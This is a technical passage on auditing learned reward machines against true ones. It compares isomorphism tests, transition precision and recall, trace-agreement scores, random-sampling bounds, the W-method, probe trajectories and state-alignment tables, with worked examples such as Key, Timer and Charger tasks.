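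More seriously, six of the CraftWorld machines were not deterministic. From one state, event a led to one successor and event b to another, and the specification did not define what happened if both occurred on the same step. Hsiung and colleagues fixed this by adding a state for that case, from which either event completes the pair. An auditor who used the original specification would have had no single true state count to compare with.

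### REMAP

Hsiung and colleagues' REMAP algorithm gives the best available evidence on how often a learned reward machine has exactly the right structure. It uses the same kind of table as L\*, but the entries are variables instead of numbers because its teacher only compares sequences. Each comparison adds an equation or an inequality between two variables. REMAP merges equal variables, so the table never needs more variables than there are possible rewards.

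On the Key task, the value of a sequence is the reward on its last step, and the empty trace has value 0. The empty trace and the single labels n, k and t all have the same value, so REMAP would first propose a machine with one state, using a constraint solver to choose its reward, say 0. The teacher would reject this machine and return a counterexample such as k t, with its true value of 1. REMAP would then add k and k t to the table. The empty trace and k have the same value, but appending t gives values of 0 and 1 respectively, so REMAP would add a column for t. The table would then have three different rows, for the empty trace, k and k t, which match the three states of the Moore machine.

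Hsiung and colleagues prove that every machine REMAP proposes has the fewest states possible given the answers so far. Each counterexample either adds at least one state or determines the value of one variable. With an exact teacher, a Moore machine with n states and r possible rewards therefore takes at most n + r − 1 proposals, or four for the Key task. Learning from comparisons takes more questions. In their experiments with an exact teacher, the number of comparisons followed 0.2114 N ln N, where N is the number of sequences in the table. For 1,000 sequences that would be about 1,460 comparisons, while L\* would need 1,000 outputs.

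With the exact teacher, REMAP always learned the correct machine. With the teacher that tests random sequences, the share of correct machines approached 1 on all 14 tasks as the teacher tested more sequences per proposal. These sequences had an average length of five, with labels drawn uniformly.

Hsiung and colleagues call this share the empirical probability of isomorphism, although they infer isomorphism from perfect accuracy on a test set. Perfect accuracy doesn't prove that the machines are the same, though any error proves that they differ. The test sets were large, with about 35,000 to 36,000 sequences for the first four tasks in each domain and between 1.4 and 24.6 million for the other CraftWorld tasks.

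The Timer task shows how random testing could miss an error. A 50-state machine that switches one step early is wrong only on sequences of exactly 50 labels that end in the treasure. Under the same length distribution, with two equally likely labels, fewer than two random sequences in a million meet this condition, so a test set of 36,000 would miss the error about 94% of the time. Hsiung and colleagues reduce this risk by adding sequences that follow the true machine's transitions, with lengths up to its number of states. Their tasks are also probably much smaller than Timer, so the inferred rates are likely to be close to the real ones. But both machines were available, so the Hopcroft-Karp check would have determined exactly whether they were equivalent in every case.

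Their other measure, regret, approached 0 in the same way. To calculate it, they trained agents with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared the average reward per step over the last part of training. They used 100 training runs for each true machine and 10 for each learned one. An audit that copies this design should use the true machine to calculate both agents' rewards. If the learned machine were used for its own agent, a machine that gave too much reward would appear to have negative regret.

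### Partial scores for transitions

An isomorphism test is pass or fail, so a Timer machine that switches one step early gets the same result as one that ignores time. Software engineers face the same problem when they reconstruct a state machine from a program's behavior and want to know how close it is to the reference machine. Walkinshaw and Bogdanov, in *Automated Comparison of State-Based Software Models*, measure differences in both language (the sequences the machines accept) and structure.

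For structure, an auditor can adapt precision and recall, two measures that are common in search and classification. First match states of the extracted machine with states of the true machine, using each state at most once. A transition counts as matched if the true machine has a transition between the corresponding states with the same label and reward. Then

precision = matched transitions ÷ transitions in M̂,

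recall = matched transitions ÷ transitions in M\*.

The table applies these scores to three candidates for the Key machine, choosing the match that gives the most matched transitions.

| Extracted machine | States | Precision | Recall | Correct on every trace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key state duplicated (A, B, C) | 3 | 5/9 | 5/6 | yes |
| Uses up the key | 2 | 5/6 | 5/6 | no |
| Gives 1 on every t | 1 | 3/3 | 3/6 | no |

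The duplicated machine is the only correct one, but it has the lowest precision. The one-state machine, which rewards treasure without the key, has perfect precision because its single state matches u₁ on all three labels. Minimizing machines before scoring them corrects the duplicated machine's score, and requiring the start states to match cuts the one-state machine's precision to 1/3.

Minimization can also sharply change the score of a wrong machine. Suppose an extracted Timer machine has 51 states in the right order, but the last one gives −1 in the treasure zone instead of +1. It matches 101 of the 102 true transitions, so both scores are 99%. Because all its states behave alike, minimization merges them into one. The minimized machine matches only one transition, and its recall drops to 1%. Both versions give the same rewards, and an agent trained on either would learn never to enter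 the treasure zone.

Transition scores therefore need a stated matching rule and should always be computed on minimized machines. Even then, they weight a transition that the agent uses constantly the same as one it never uses. A list of the differences may be more useful than a ratio. Bogdanov and Walkinshaw (2009), in *Computing the Structural Difference between State-Based Models*, present PLTSDiff, an algorithm that finds the structural differences between two machines. For the machine that uses up the key, such a list would contain one wrong transition, which an auditor could understand at once.

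### Looser kinds of sameness

All these tests require the extracted machine to give the same rewards as the true one on every trace. That may be more than the training data can determine, or more than the agent needs.

One looser requirement is that the machines rank traces in the same order. Hsiung and colleagues rank traces by the reward on the last step. Equivalent machines can then have different reward values as long as the order of those values is the same, so their minimal Moore machines still have the same states and transitions. An auditor can run the isomorphism test and ignore the reward values.

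This no longer works if people rank whole trajectories by their return. Consider a Key machine that gives 1 for the first treasure step with the key and 2 for each later one. Its returns are 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on, while the true returns are 0, 1, 2, 3. It ranks every pair of trajectories correctly, but it needs three states to track whether the agent has already collected a reward. If a network learned this machine, its extracted machine would fail both the state count and the isomorphism test, even though no ranking could show that the network was wrong.

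The same order doesn't guarantee the same behavior either. Suppose the agent can choose between one certain treasure step and a 40% chance of two. Under the true machine, the certain step is worth 1 and the gamble 0.8, so the agent should take the certain step. Under the three-state machine, the gamble is worth 1.2, so the agent would gamble.

Order by last reward has a similar weakness. Suppose the agent in the Charger task has 90 steps to divide between charging and collecting treasure. Its best plan is to charge for 45 steps and collect 0.9 on each of the other 45, for a return of 40.5. A machine that squares every reward preserves their order, but under that machine the best plan is to charge for the full 50 steps, which has a true return of 40.

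Another option is to require equal rewards only on traces that the environment can produce. If the environment has finitely many states, an auditor can check this by running both machines through it together and comparing their rewards at every reachable combination of the environment's state and the two machines' states. The drawback is that the minimal machine may no longer be unique. For example, events a and b can lead to different successors in some CraftWorld machines. If a and b never happen on the same step, such a machine can treat a step with both as if only a had happened, or as if only b had. The two versions have the same number of states and give the same rewards on every possible trace, but they are not isomorphic.

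### What an agent's policy can reveal

The loosest requirement is that both machines lead to the same optimal behavior. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) examines how much of a machine an observer can recover from behavior alone. The agent maximizes its return plus a bonus for choosing actions at random, so its action probabilities also reflect the size of the rewards. The observer sees the environment state, the labels so far and the action probabilities, but not the rewards or the machine's state. Two machines are policy-equivalent if their optimal policies look identical to this observer. Machines that give the same rewards on every trace are policy-equivalent, but machines that give different rewards can be too.

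Shehab and colleagues infer the machine from differences in the agent's behavior. If the agent acts differently in the same environment state after two label sequences, those sequences must lead to different machine states. Their algorithm collects such pairs and uses a logic solver to find the smallest machine in which the two sequences of each pair lead to different states. It then looks for reward values that would make the observed policy optimal. They prove that label sequences of length |S|u² are enough to recover a policy-equivalent machine, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper limit on the number of machine states.

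In practice, much shorter sequences can be enough. For a task in which the agent patrols four rooms in order, the formula gives a length of 256, but sequences of up to 6 labels left only six solutions. These solutions differed only in how they named the three states other than the start, which can be done in 3! ways, so the algorithm had found the true machine. When Shehab and colleagues put a hallway between the rooms, they used sequences of up to 9 labels to recover the machine, because the agent must pass through the hallway to reach each new room.

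In another task, policy equivalence did not uniquely identify the true machine. A robot has to stack blocks in two configurations in sequence while avoiding a bad one. It receives a reward of 1 on every step after it succeeds, but if it passes through the bad configuration, it receives 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. The true machine has four states, but the algorithm found a three-state machine that fits the policy equally well. Once the robot has succeeded or failed, its actions no longer affect its reward, so it acts at random in both cases and the observer can't tell which has happened. A machine can represent both outcomes with one state if it gives the full value of success as a single reward on entering that state. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Shehab and colleagues use, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth the same as a single reward of 100.

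Allowing four states produced more than 1,000 solutions for the same data. A task in which a robot arm had to touch three colored targets in order left less ambiguity, but a million trajectories still led to two different machines. Removing the pairs that the algorithm had wrongly marked as different did not help to choose between the two machines.

Comparing the three-state stacking machine with the true one would show that it merges success and failure into one state. This mistake does not affect the policy for this robot in this environment. But if a designer later gave the robot an action that ended the episode, the robot would have a reason to continue after succeeding that it would not have after failing. The three-state machine could not produce that difference in behavior.

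## Scoring behavior: agreement on traces

A more direct way to compare two reward machines is to run both on the same traces and compare the rewards. This doesn't require matching their states, and it also works on the network itself if the auditor first rounds its outputs to the legal rewards.

Suppose the auditor has many traces of T labels each. Let r\*ᵢ be the true reward at step i and r̂ᵢ the reward from the machine under test. Four scores are useful:

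- **Step agreement** is the share of all steps on which r̂ᵢ = r\*ᵢ.
- **Trace agreement** is the share of traces on which r̂ᵢ = r\*ᵢ at every step.
- **Return error** is the average over traces of (Σᵢ r̂ᵢ − Σᵢ r\*ᵢ)².
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of two agreement rates, one for the steps on which the true machine pays a reward and one for the steps on which it pays nothing.

Balanced accuracy corrects for rare rewards. If the true machine gives a reward on 3 steps in 100, a machine that never gives one has a step agreement of 97%, but its balanced accuracy is only 50% because it gets every rewarded step wrong.

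### A machine that ignores the key

The one-state Key machine gives a reward of 1 on every t, whether or not the agent has the key. Its scores are easy to calculate for random traces of 100 labels in which n, k and t are equally likely.

The machine is wrong at step i if label i is t and none of the i − 1 labels before it is k. The probability of this is (1/3)(2/3)^(i−1), so the expected number of wrong steps per trace is

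Σᵢ (1/3)(2/3)^(i−1) = 1 − (2/3)^100 ≈ 1.

About one step in 100 is wrong, which gives a step agreement of 99%.

The n labels don't affect trace agreement because neither machine gives a reward or changes state on n. The one-state machine makes an error somewhere in the trace if the first label other than n is t instead of k. This happens half the time, so the machine is wrong on about half of all traces.

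The return error depends on the number of treasure steps before the first k. This number is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8 and so on, so its mean is 1 and its mean square is 3. The table compares these scores with those of a machine that never gives a reward.

| Score on random traces of 100 labels | Pays on every t | Never pays |
|---|---|---|
| Step agreement | 99.0% | 67.7% |
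| Trace agreement | 50% | about 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99.3% | 50% |
| Return error | 3 | about 1,070 |

Balanced accuracy is no help with the machine that ignores the key, and even rates it slightly higher than step agreement does. All the errors fall on unpaid steps, and most unpaid steps are n or k steps that the machine gets right. Splitting the steps by the true machine's transitions works better:

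| True state and label | Steps per trace | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ on n | 1.0 | 100% |
| u₀ on k | 1.0 | 100% |
| u₀ on t | 1.0 | 0% |
| u₁ on n, k or t | 32.3 each | 100% |

The 0% agreement on one transition shows exactly what is wrong. An auditor who has the true machine can always make this table, because running it gives the true state at every step.

Step agreement also depends heavily on trace length. The one-state machine makes no further errors once a k has occurred, so longer traces only add correct steps. It is wrong on 9.8% of steps in traces of 10 labels, 1% in traces of 100 and 0.1% in traces of 1,000, although it is wrong on half of the traces at each length. The single-label trace t is enough to show that the machine is wrong.

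Comparing only the last reward of each trace makes the effect of length much stronger. Hsiung and colleagues make this comparison on random sequences with an average length of five, where the one-state machine would get the last reward wrong one time in seven. On traces of 100 labels, it would be wrong about once in 10¹⁸ traces, because the last label would have to be the first treasure step that matters, with no k before it.

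Trace agreement has a different weakness. It treats one wrong step the same as a hundred. For example, if two labels are equally likely, the Timer machine that switches to +1 one step early is wrong on the half of all traces whose 50th label is t. Its trace agreement is 50%, its step agreement is 99.5% and its return error is 2, so on random traces it looks about as bad as the one-state Key machine. But it is never wrong on more than one step per trace, while the Key machine is wrong on all 100 steps of a trace that contains only t. The largest possible difference in return clearly separates the two cases, since it is 2 for the Timer machine and 100 for the Key machine. If the auditor has both the extracted machine and the known one written down, a program can calculate this maximum exactly by working backward from the last step over all pairs of states.

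### Reward error and return error in the navigation tasks

Early and colleagues report the mean squared error of both returns and single rewards. Each cell below gives the return error first and the reward error second.

| Design | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 130.8; 0.217 | 22.24; 0.068 | 7.764; 0.011 | 7.783; 0.025 | 2.297; 0.000075 |
| Embedding Space LSTM | 3.151; 101.8 | 13.04; 3.033 | 0.360; 0.010 | 0.689; 0.037 | 0.416; 0.001202 |
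| Instance Space LSTM | 7.313; 0.263 | 11.13; 0.069 | 0.488; 0.002 | 0.628; 0.005 | 1.223; 0.000093 |
| Instance Space LSTM with skip connection | 0.605; 0.073 | 5.307; 0.026 | 0.391; 0.001 | 0.125; 0.001 | 0.501; 0.000074 |

The figures are averages over ten trained networks, except for Lunar Lander, where they cover only the five with the lowest reward error. The Lunar Lander rewards are also divided by 100, so that column is not comparable with the others.

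The return error and the reward error can differ greatly because errors at single steps can add up or cancel out. If the step errors are independent and average zero, the return error is T times the reward error, or 100 times in the navigation tasks. If every step has the same error, the return error is T² times the reward error, or 10,000 times in those tasks. If the step errors in each trajectory cancel exactly, the return error is zero, however large the step errors are.

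In the Key task, the return error of the network without memory is about 700 times its reward error. Its errors therefore tend to have the same sign within a trajectory, as one would expect if it pays too much on every treasure step without the key or too little on every treasure step with it. The one-state machine has a ratio of 300 on random traces. (Its reward error there is 0.01, very close to the network's 0.011, but this is a coincidence, since the two figures come from very different traces.)

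On the Key task, the return error and the reward error lead to similar conclusions when compared proportionally, although they differ greatly in size. The skip connection design cuts the return error of 7.764 by a factor of 20, and it cuts the reward error from 0.011 to 0.001, a factor of about 11. Since the published 0.001 is rounded, the second factor could be anywhere from 7 to 23.

The disagreement is much greater in other columns. On Timer, the plain Instance Space LSTM has a return error of 7.3, compared with 130.8 for the network without memory, but its reward error is slightly higher (0.263 against 0.217). On Moving, it halves the return error and leaves the reward error unchanged. On Lunar Lander, even the skip connection design has almost the same reward error as the network without memory, but less than a quarter of its return error. An auditor who looked only at reward error would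 conclude that memory made no difference in these cases.

The Embedding Space LSTM shows the opposite problem. On Timer, its return error is only 3.2 but its reward error is 101.8, though every true reward is −1, 0 or 1. Its rewards are differences between successive return predictions, so they add up to the final prediction, but training does not constrain the intermediate predictions. Two errors per trajectory, one of +71 and one of −71, would produce a reward error of about this size. The reward error has a standard error of 60, so a few of the ten networks probably account for most of it.

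Training minimizes the return error, so the reward error is the more independent check, and an audit should report both. A low return error alone is not enough. In Lunar Lander, the Embedding Space LSTM has the lowest return error, but agents trained on its rewards almost never learned to hover.

### The choice of test traces

Each of these scores is an average over a set of traces, and the choice of traces can affect the score more than the machine does. The table gives three sets of 100-step traces for the one-state Key machine.

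| Source of the traces | Step agreement | Trace agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 99% | 50% |
| Agent that has learned the true task | 100% | 100% |
| Agent trained on the one-state machine | about 10% | 0% |

An agent that has learned the true task fetches the key first, so it never visits the part of the task where the one-state machine is wrong. An agent trained on the one-state machine has no reason to fetch the key. If it reaches the treasure in 10 steps and stays there, it collects 90 rewards that the true machine would not give. This second agent's traces matter most if someone plans to train on the learned reward, but they are available only after an agent has trained on it.

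Held-out data from the network's own training set has a less obvious bias. The way Early and colleagues selected their data probably left few examples of long treasure visits without the key. They suggest that adding a class for such visits might have prevented the drift in their best Key model. A test set from the same collection has the same gap, so testing on it can't show that the gap harmed the model.

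Random labels can be drawn in more than one way, and the choice affects the score. If labels are sets of events, the Key task has four: nothing, key, treasure, and both at once. When all four are equally likely, the one-state machine is wrong on a third of long traces instead of half. The fourth label never occurs in the environment, so a quarter of the test steps are impossible. The problem grows with the number of events. With ten events, choosing uniformly among all 1,024 sets means that about five events happen on a typical step.

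### How many random traces are enough

Suppose two machines differ on more than a share ε of the traces from some distribution. The probability that m independent traces from this distribution show no difference is then less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). To keep this probability below δ, the auditor needs

m ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ).

For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the auditor needs 300 traces. If the machines agree on all 300, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that they differ on at most 1% of traces from that distribution. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 traces. A single disagreement among the 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

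Hsiung and colleagues need more traces because their learner proposes a series of machines, and each check is another chance for a wrong one to pass. They require (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + k ln 2) traces for the k-th proposal, which limits the chance of wrongly passing it to δ/2^k. These chances add up to less than δ however many machines the learner proposes. At the same 1% error tolerance and 95% confidence, the first check takes 369 traces and the tenth takes 993. A single check of a finished machine takes 300, provided the auditor did not already use those traces to build or correct it.

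Although the traces have to be independent, the steps within a trace are not. Three hundred traces of 100 labels contain 30,000 steps, and an auditor who treated the steps as independent would claim a bound of 0.01% on the step error. But a flaw that affects every step in 1% of traces has a step error of 1%, and a sample of 300 traces would contain none of the affected traces about 5% of the time.

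The guarantee also covers only the distribution that the traces came from. If no trace is more than c times as likely under another distribution, the bound there is cε, which is useful when the two distributions are similar. But an agent that always produces the same trace of 100 labels makes that trace 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) times as likely as random labels do, which makes the bound useless. A million traces from an agent that has learned the true task would show no disagreement for the one-state Key machine.

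In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss and colleagues cite a case that suggests this happens in practice. Gorman and Sproat trained a recurrent network to normalize numbers, and it made no errors on 2.2 million development samples. If these had been fresh samples from the same distribution as the blind test set, the error rate would very probably have been below 1.4 in a million, which would mean less than one error on average in the 240,000 test samples, but the network still made occasional errors on the test set. Either the test samples differed from the development samples, or the development set had already influenced the choice of network.

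Weiss and colleagues also measured how well random traces find differences between a network and an extracted automaton. They trained networks to accept strings of letters and parentheses if the parentheses were balanced. For one network, random sampling found two counterexamples in 400 seconds, and the resulting automaton handled parentheses nested two deep and agreed with the network on 87% of the training strings. Within the same time limit, their search of the network's hidden space found ten counterexamples, and the resulting automaton handled eight levels and agreed on 99.98%. One of the ten was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, although it had made no errors on about 44,600 training strings. More random strings would have helped very little, because random strings over 28 symbols almost never contain deep nesting.

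### The W-method

Engineers use a more systematic approach, the W-method of Chow and Vasilevskii, to test software and hardware against a finite-state specification. The method turns the specification into a finite list of tests. According to *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026), a black box that passes all the tests and has no more states than the specification is guaranteed to give the same outputs as the specification on every possible input. In an audit, the specification can be the true machine and the black box can be the network. The method can also compare the network with an extracted machine, as the equivalence check that L\* needs.

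The tests combine three ingredients, two of which *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) calls the state cover and the characterization set:

- The state cover contains a trace that leads to each state of the specification. For the Key machine, the empty trace leads to u₀ and k leads to u₁.
- The characterization set contains enough suffixes to tell any two states apart. For the Key machine, t is enough.
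- The tester also assumes a maximum number e of extra states that the black box may have beyond those of the specification. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) treats this number as a measure of uncertainty about the black box.

Each test starts with a trace from the state cover, continues with any sequence of up to e + 1 labels, and ends with a suffix from the characterization set. With e = 0, and without tests that are only the beginning of longer ones, the Key machine needs five:

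n t, t t, k n t, k k t, k t t.

The five traces together cover every transition, each followed by a t that shows which state it led to. The one-state machine fails on the first label of t t, and the machine that uses up the key fails on the last label of k t t. If a black box has at most two states, matching all five traces is therefore enough to prove it correct.

The same construction gives short lists for larger machines.

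| Task | States | Suffixes needed | Tests with e = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 2 | t | 5 |
| Timer | 51 | 50 treasure steps in a row | 52 |
| Charger | 51 | t | 103 |

The 52 Timer tests are certain to catch the machine that switches one step early, a machine that tens of thousands of short random sequences would probably miss. Random traces of 100 labels would also catch it quickly, so much of the tests' advantage comes from their length. Two of the 52 tests have 101 labels, one more than an episode allows.

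The weak point is the assumption about extra states. For the Key machine, the number of tests is 5 × 3^e, so it triples with each extra state assumed. To be sure of catching a network that starts giving reward on the twentieth treasure step in a row without the key (20 states), the tester would have to assume e = 18, which requires about 1.9 billion traces. In general, the total length of the tests can grow as fast as p^(e+1) n³ for a specification with n states and p labels, according to *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016).

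A tester also has no good reason to choose any particular e for a recurrent network. The network's hidden state is a vector of real numbers, so it may behave like a machine with a huge number of states. Ordinary software has the same problem on a smaller scale. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) points out that one additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. The paper proposes assuming instead that a tester can reach every state of the black box by a trace from a chosen set, such as the state cover, followed by at most a few arbitrary labels. The number of extra states this allows grows exponentially with the number of arbitrary labels. This assumption suits a network with many extra states that are all easy to reach, but tests based on it would still miss the error on the twentieth treasure step, because the relevant state is 18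 labels from the start.

The agent also cannot physically produce many of the tests, so k t t, for example, has to become something like k n n n t t. The added n steps change nothing in the true machine, but they may change the network's hidden state. The longer trace is still a good test, but passing it does not show that the network would pass the original, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Probe trajectories

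An auditor who suspects a particular error can test for it with far fewer traces. Early and colleagues wrote four probe trajectories by hand for each task. In the Timer probes, the agent enters the treasure zone at the right time, too early, or too late, or enters at the right time but then moves in and out before settling. In the Charger probes, the agent charges for too short a time, too long, or about right, or keeps leaving the charging zone.

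In two of the Key probes, the agent enters the treasure zone without the key. In the first, it passes through the zone, fetches the key and returns, and the best model's hidden state tracks this correctly. In the second, it stays in the zone for a long time without the key, which makes the hidden state drift. Both probes would expose the one-state machine, but only the second exposes the fault in the LSTM.

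A rough calculation suggests that the test set very probably contained no episode that exposes this fault. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a reward of 1 on each of the last 70 steps of such an episode. The return is then wrong by 70, and the squared error is 4,900. In a test set of 500 trajectories, which would be a tenth of the data, one such episode would add 9.8 to the model's return error, but the average for this design is only 0.391. The same episode would add only 0.0014 to the reward error, which is easy to overlook.

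The auditor can use the true machine to decide where to look for similar faults. A label that leaves a state unchanged should still do so after many repetitions, but a network's memory may drift. The Key machine has five such loops: n and t in u₀, and n, k and t in u₁. For the loops on t, one long trace is enough, because every step shows a reward. For the others, the auditor has to end the trace with a t and vary the number of repetitions, which takes at most about 100 traces per loop. A few hundred traces would therefore cover every fault of this kind within an episode, including the one that takes 1.9 billion tests to rule out with the W-method.

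Probes are not a random sample, so they do not give an error rate, and passing them rules out only the errors their author thought of. Early and colleagues also show them only for the best of the ten skip-connection networks on each task. Running the long Key probe on the other nine would show whether the drift is peculiar to one network or a regular result of training on this data.

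## Finding redundant, spurious and merged states

The long Key probe shows that Early and colleagues' best network mishandles an agent that waits in the treasure zone without the key. A probe like this shows that a reward is wrong, but not which part of the machine causes the error. To find that part, an auditor has to match the extracted machine's states with those of the true machine.

### The alignment table

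An auditor runs both machines on the same prefix (the beginning of a trace) and notes the state in which each one stops. After many prefixes, the auditor counts the results in a table with a row for each extracted state and a column for each true state. If both machines are written down, the auditor can also fill the table without sampling, by following pairs of states as in the Hopcroft-Karp check until every reachable pair has appeared. Machines with five and two states have at most ten pairs, so this search is short.

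The true machine should be minimal, so that any two columns represent states with different future rewards. A row with entries in two columns is then a merged state. If two rows have entries only in the same column, the extracted machine has split one true state in two, but the table alone can't show whether the two extracted states differ in their future rewards. If they give the same rewards on every continuation, one of them is redundant and minimization removes it. Otherwise, at least one of them gives wrong rewards on some continuation, and it is spurious if it behaves like no true state.

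An empty column usually means that the prefixes were too short. With prefixes of up to 20 labels, 30 of the Charger task's 51 columns stay empty. A one-to-one table doesn't prove that the machine is correct, because the table doesn't include rewards. For example, the states of the Timer machine whose last state gives −1 instead of +1 still match those of the true machine one to one.

An auditor can make the same table for clusters of hidden vectors before building a machine. The ambiguity score of Muškardin and colleagues measures how mixed a cluster's row is. It detects merged states but not redundant ones, because it stays at zero when each row has entries in only one column, even if several clusters share that column.

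### A redundant state: the agent's horizontal position

In the best Key network of Early and colleagues, the regions for "key" and "no key" each split further by horizontal position. Suppose a clustering turns them into four states, and the auditor splits each of the labels n, k and t into a left and a right version so that the machine can follow the agent's position. There are 36 prefixes of two labels, and they fill the table like this:

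| Extracted state | Prefixes ending in u₀ (no key) | Prefixes ending in u₁ (key) |
|---|---|---|
| No key, left | 8 | 0 |
| No key, right | 8 | 0 |
| Key, left | 0 | 10 |
| Key, right | 0 | 10 |

Each column has two rows. If the rewards depend only on the key, minimization combines the rows in pairs and leaves the two-state machine.

With the original three labels, the same clustering would make the first n lead to a left cluster in some episodes and a right cluster in others, depending on where the agent starts. A rule that keeps only the most frequent transition would keep the transition to one side and might leave the other side's states unreachable.

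Minimization shows only that the split is redundant in the extracted machine. To test the network itself, the auditor can run one trajectory from each starting zone, have them meet at the same point on the same step, and continue both with identical positions and actions. Any difference in the later rewards must then come from the network's memory. In Early and colleagues' probes, the hidden states of two agents that fetch the key from opposite starting zones follow very similar paths apart from their starting points, which is some evidence that the split is harmless.

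### A merged state: 51 charge levels in three clusters

Suppose a clustering divides the Charger task's 51 charge levels into three equal bands.

| Cluster | Charging steps so far | True reward per treasure step | Levels that stay in the cluster after one more charging step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 16 | 0 to 0.32 | 16 of 17 |
| B | 17 to 33 | 0.34 to 0.66 | 16 of 17 |
| C | 34 to 50 | 0.68 to 1 | 17 of 17 |

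This coarse summary loses B and C if all levels are equally common in the data. Charging then leads from A back to A 16 times out of 17, so under the most-frequent-transition rule the extracted machine never leaves A. Minimization deletes B and C because they are unreachable, leaving a one-state machine that gives 0.16, the average of A's rewards, on every treasure step.

The alignment table for the clusters has three rows with 17 entries each, while the table for the finished machine has one row with 51. The clustering therefore caused part of the merging, and the transition rule caused the rest.

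A better transition rule would not fix the three bands, because a machine has to count 17 charging steps to leave A at the right time, and three states are too few to count that far. On a long run of charging steps, a three-state machine repeats a state after at most three steps. It can separate the first two levels from all the others, for example, but it can't divide the whole range evenly.

An auditor can confirm a merged state by taking two prefixes that lead to it from different columns and finding a continuation on which their true rewards differ. For example, the empty prefix and a prefix of 16 charging steps both lead to cluster A, but on a treasure step the true machine gives 0 after the first and 0.32 after the second. The extracted machine gives the same reward after both, so at least one of its rewards must be wrong. The largest such difference within a row is a useful measure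 of how serious the merging is. It is 0.32 for cluster A and 1 for the one-state machine.

Some merged states are also spurious. The single state of the Key machine that gives a reward on every t behaves exactly like u₁, so it is merged but not spurious. The state that always gives 0.16 does not behave like any true charge level, so it is both merged and spurious.

### A spurious state: the waiting machine

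The waiting machine is a Key machine with a fault like the one in Early and colleagues' long probe. It starts to give reward after three consecutive treasure steps without the key.

| State | on n | on k | on t |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₀ (not waiting) | stay, pay 0 | go to K, pay 0 | go to w₁, pay 0 |
| w₁ (one step) | go to w₀, pay 0 | go to K, pay 0 | go to w₂, pay 0 |
| w₂ (two steps) | go to w₀, pay 0 | go to K, pay 0 | go to w₃, pay 0 |
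| w₃ (three or more) | go to w₀, pay 0 | go to K, pay 0 | stay, pay 1 |
| K (key) | stay, pay 0 | stay, pay 0 | stay, pay 1 |

There are 81 prefixes of four labels, and aligning the machine on all of them gives this table:

| Extracted state | Prefixes ending in u₀ | Prefixes ending in u₁ | Shortest continuation that separates it from u₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₀ | 8 | 0 | t t t t |
| w₁ | 4 | 0 | t t t |
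| w₂ | 2 | 0 | t t |
| w₃ | 2 | 0 | t |
| K | 0 | 65 | t |

Minimization removes none of the four states, because the continuations in the last column also separate them from each other. The counts look like redundancy only because all four rows fall in one column. By the strict definition all four states are spurious, including the start state, because each can lead to a reward that u₀ never gives. The last column is more informative than the definition here, because its continuations get shorter toward w₃, where the wrong reward occurs.

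The shortest distinguishing trace is t t t t, on which the true machine gives rewards 0, 0, 0, 0 and the waiting machine gives 0, 0, 0, 1. The two machines give the same rewards on every other trace of up to four labels. If the three labels are equally likely, a random four-label trace is t t t t with probability 1/81, so the probability that 100 such traces don't include it is (80/81)¹⁰⁰, or about 29%. Reducing this probability below 5% takes about 240 traces.

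Making random traces longer has limited benefit, because the first k ends any chance of seeing the fault. Even a very long trace has only a 1 in 41 chance of containing four treasure steps in a row before its first k, so 100 such traces still miss the fault about 8% of the time. The W-method will always catch it with 135 tests if the tester allows for three extra states. If both machines are written down, the search through pairs finds it directly.

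A small change makes the same fault look like merging. A clustering would probably assign the drifted hidden vectors from Early and colleagues' probe to K, so the machine would have no w₃ and go from w₂ straight to K. The row for K would then have entries in both columns, because k and t t t both lead there. The two versions differ when the agent leaves the treasure zone and returns. After t t t n t, the four-state version gives reward and the five-state version doesn't. The published probe can't distinguish them, because the agent stays in the zone until the episode ends.

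### Compression and distinction

A table of states becomes impractical when the true machine is very large. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses sampling to test for the same two mistakes, splitting and merging. It studies sequence models, networks that predict the next symbol of a sequence, in settings where a finite automaton determines which symbols are valid. Checking whether the model's predictions are valid is a weak test, as the paper shows with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a model that always chooses a column at random, ignoring the board, makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions.

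Their alternative looks at longer continuations. For true states q₁ and q₂, the boundary is the set of shortest continuations that are valid from q₁ but not from q₂. For two prefixes that lead to these states, the model has a boundary of its own, made up of the shortest continuations that it accepts after the first prefix but not after the second. Then

recall = the share of the true boundary on which the model also accepts after the first prefix and rejects after the second,

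precision = the share of the model's boundary that is valid from q₁ and invalid from q₂.

The distinction metric uses both scores for prefixes that lead to different states. The compression metric uses prefixes that lead to the same state, so the true boundary is empty. The model gets a precision of 1 if its boundary is also empty, and 0 if it treats the prefixes differently on any continuation.

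In the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues turned taxi rides in Manhattan into sequences of compass directions and trained transformers to predict the next turn. The true automaton has a state for every pair of current intersection and destination, or about 21 million states for 4,580 intersections. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third on random walks.

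| Training data | Valid next turns | Location read from the network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

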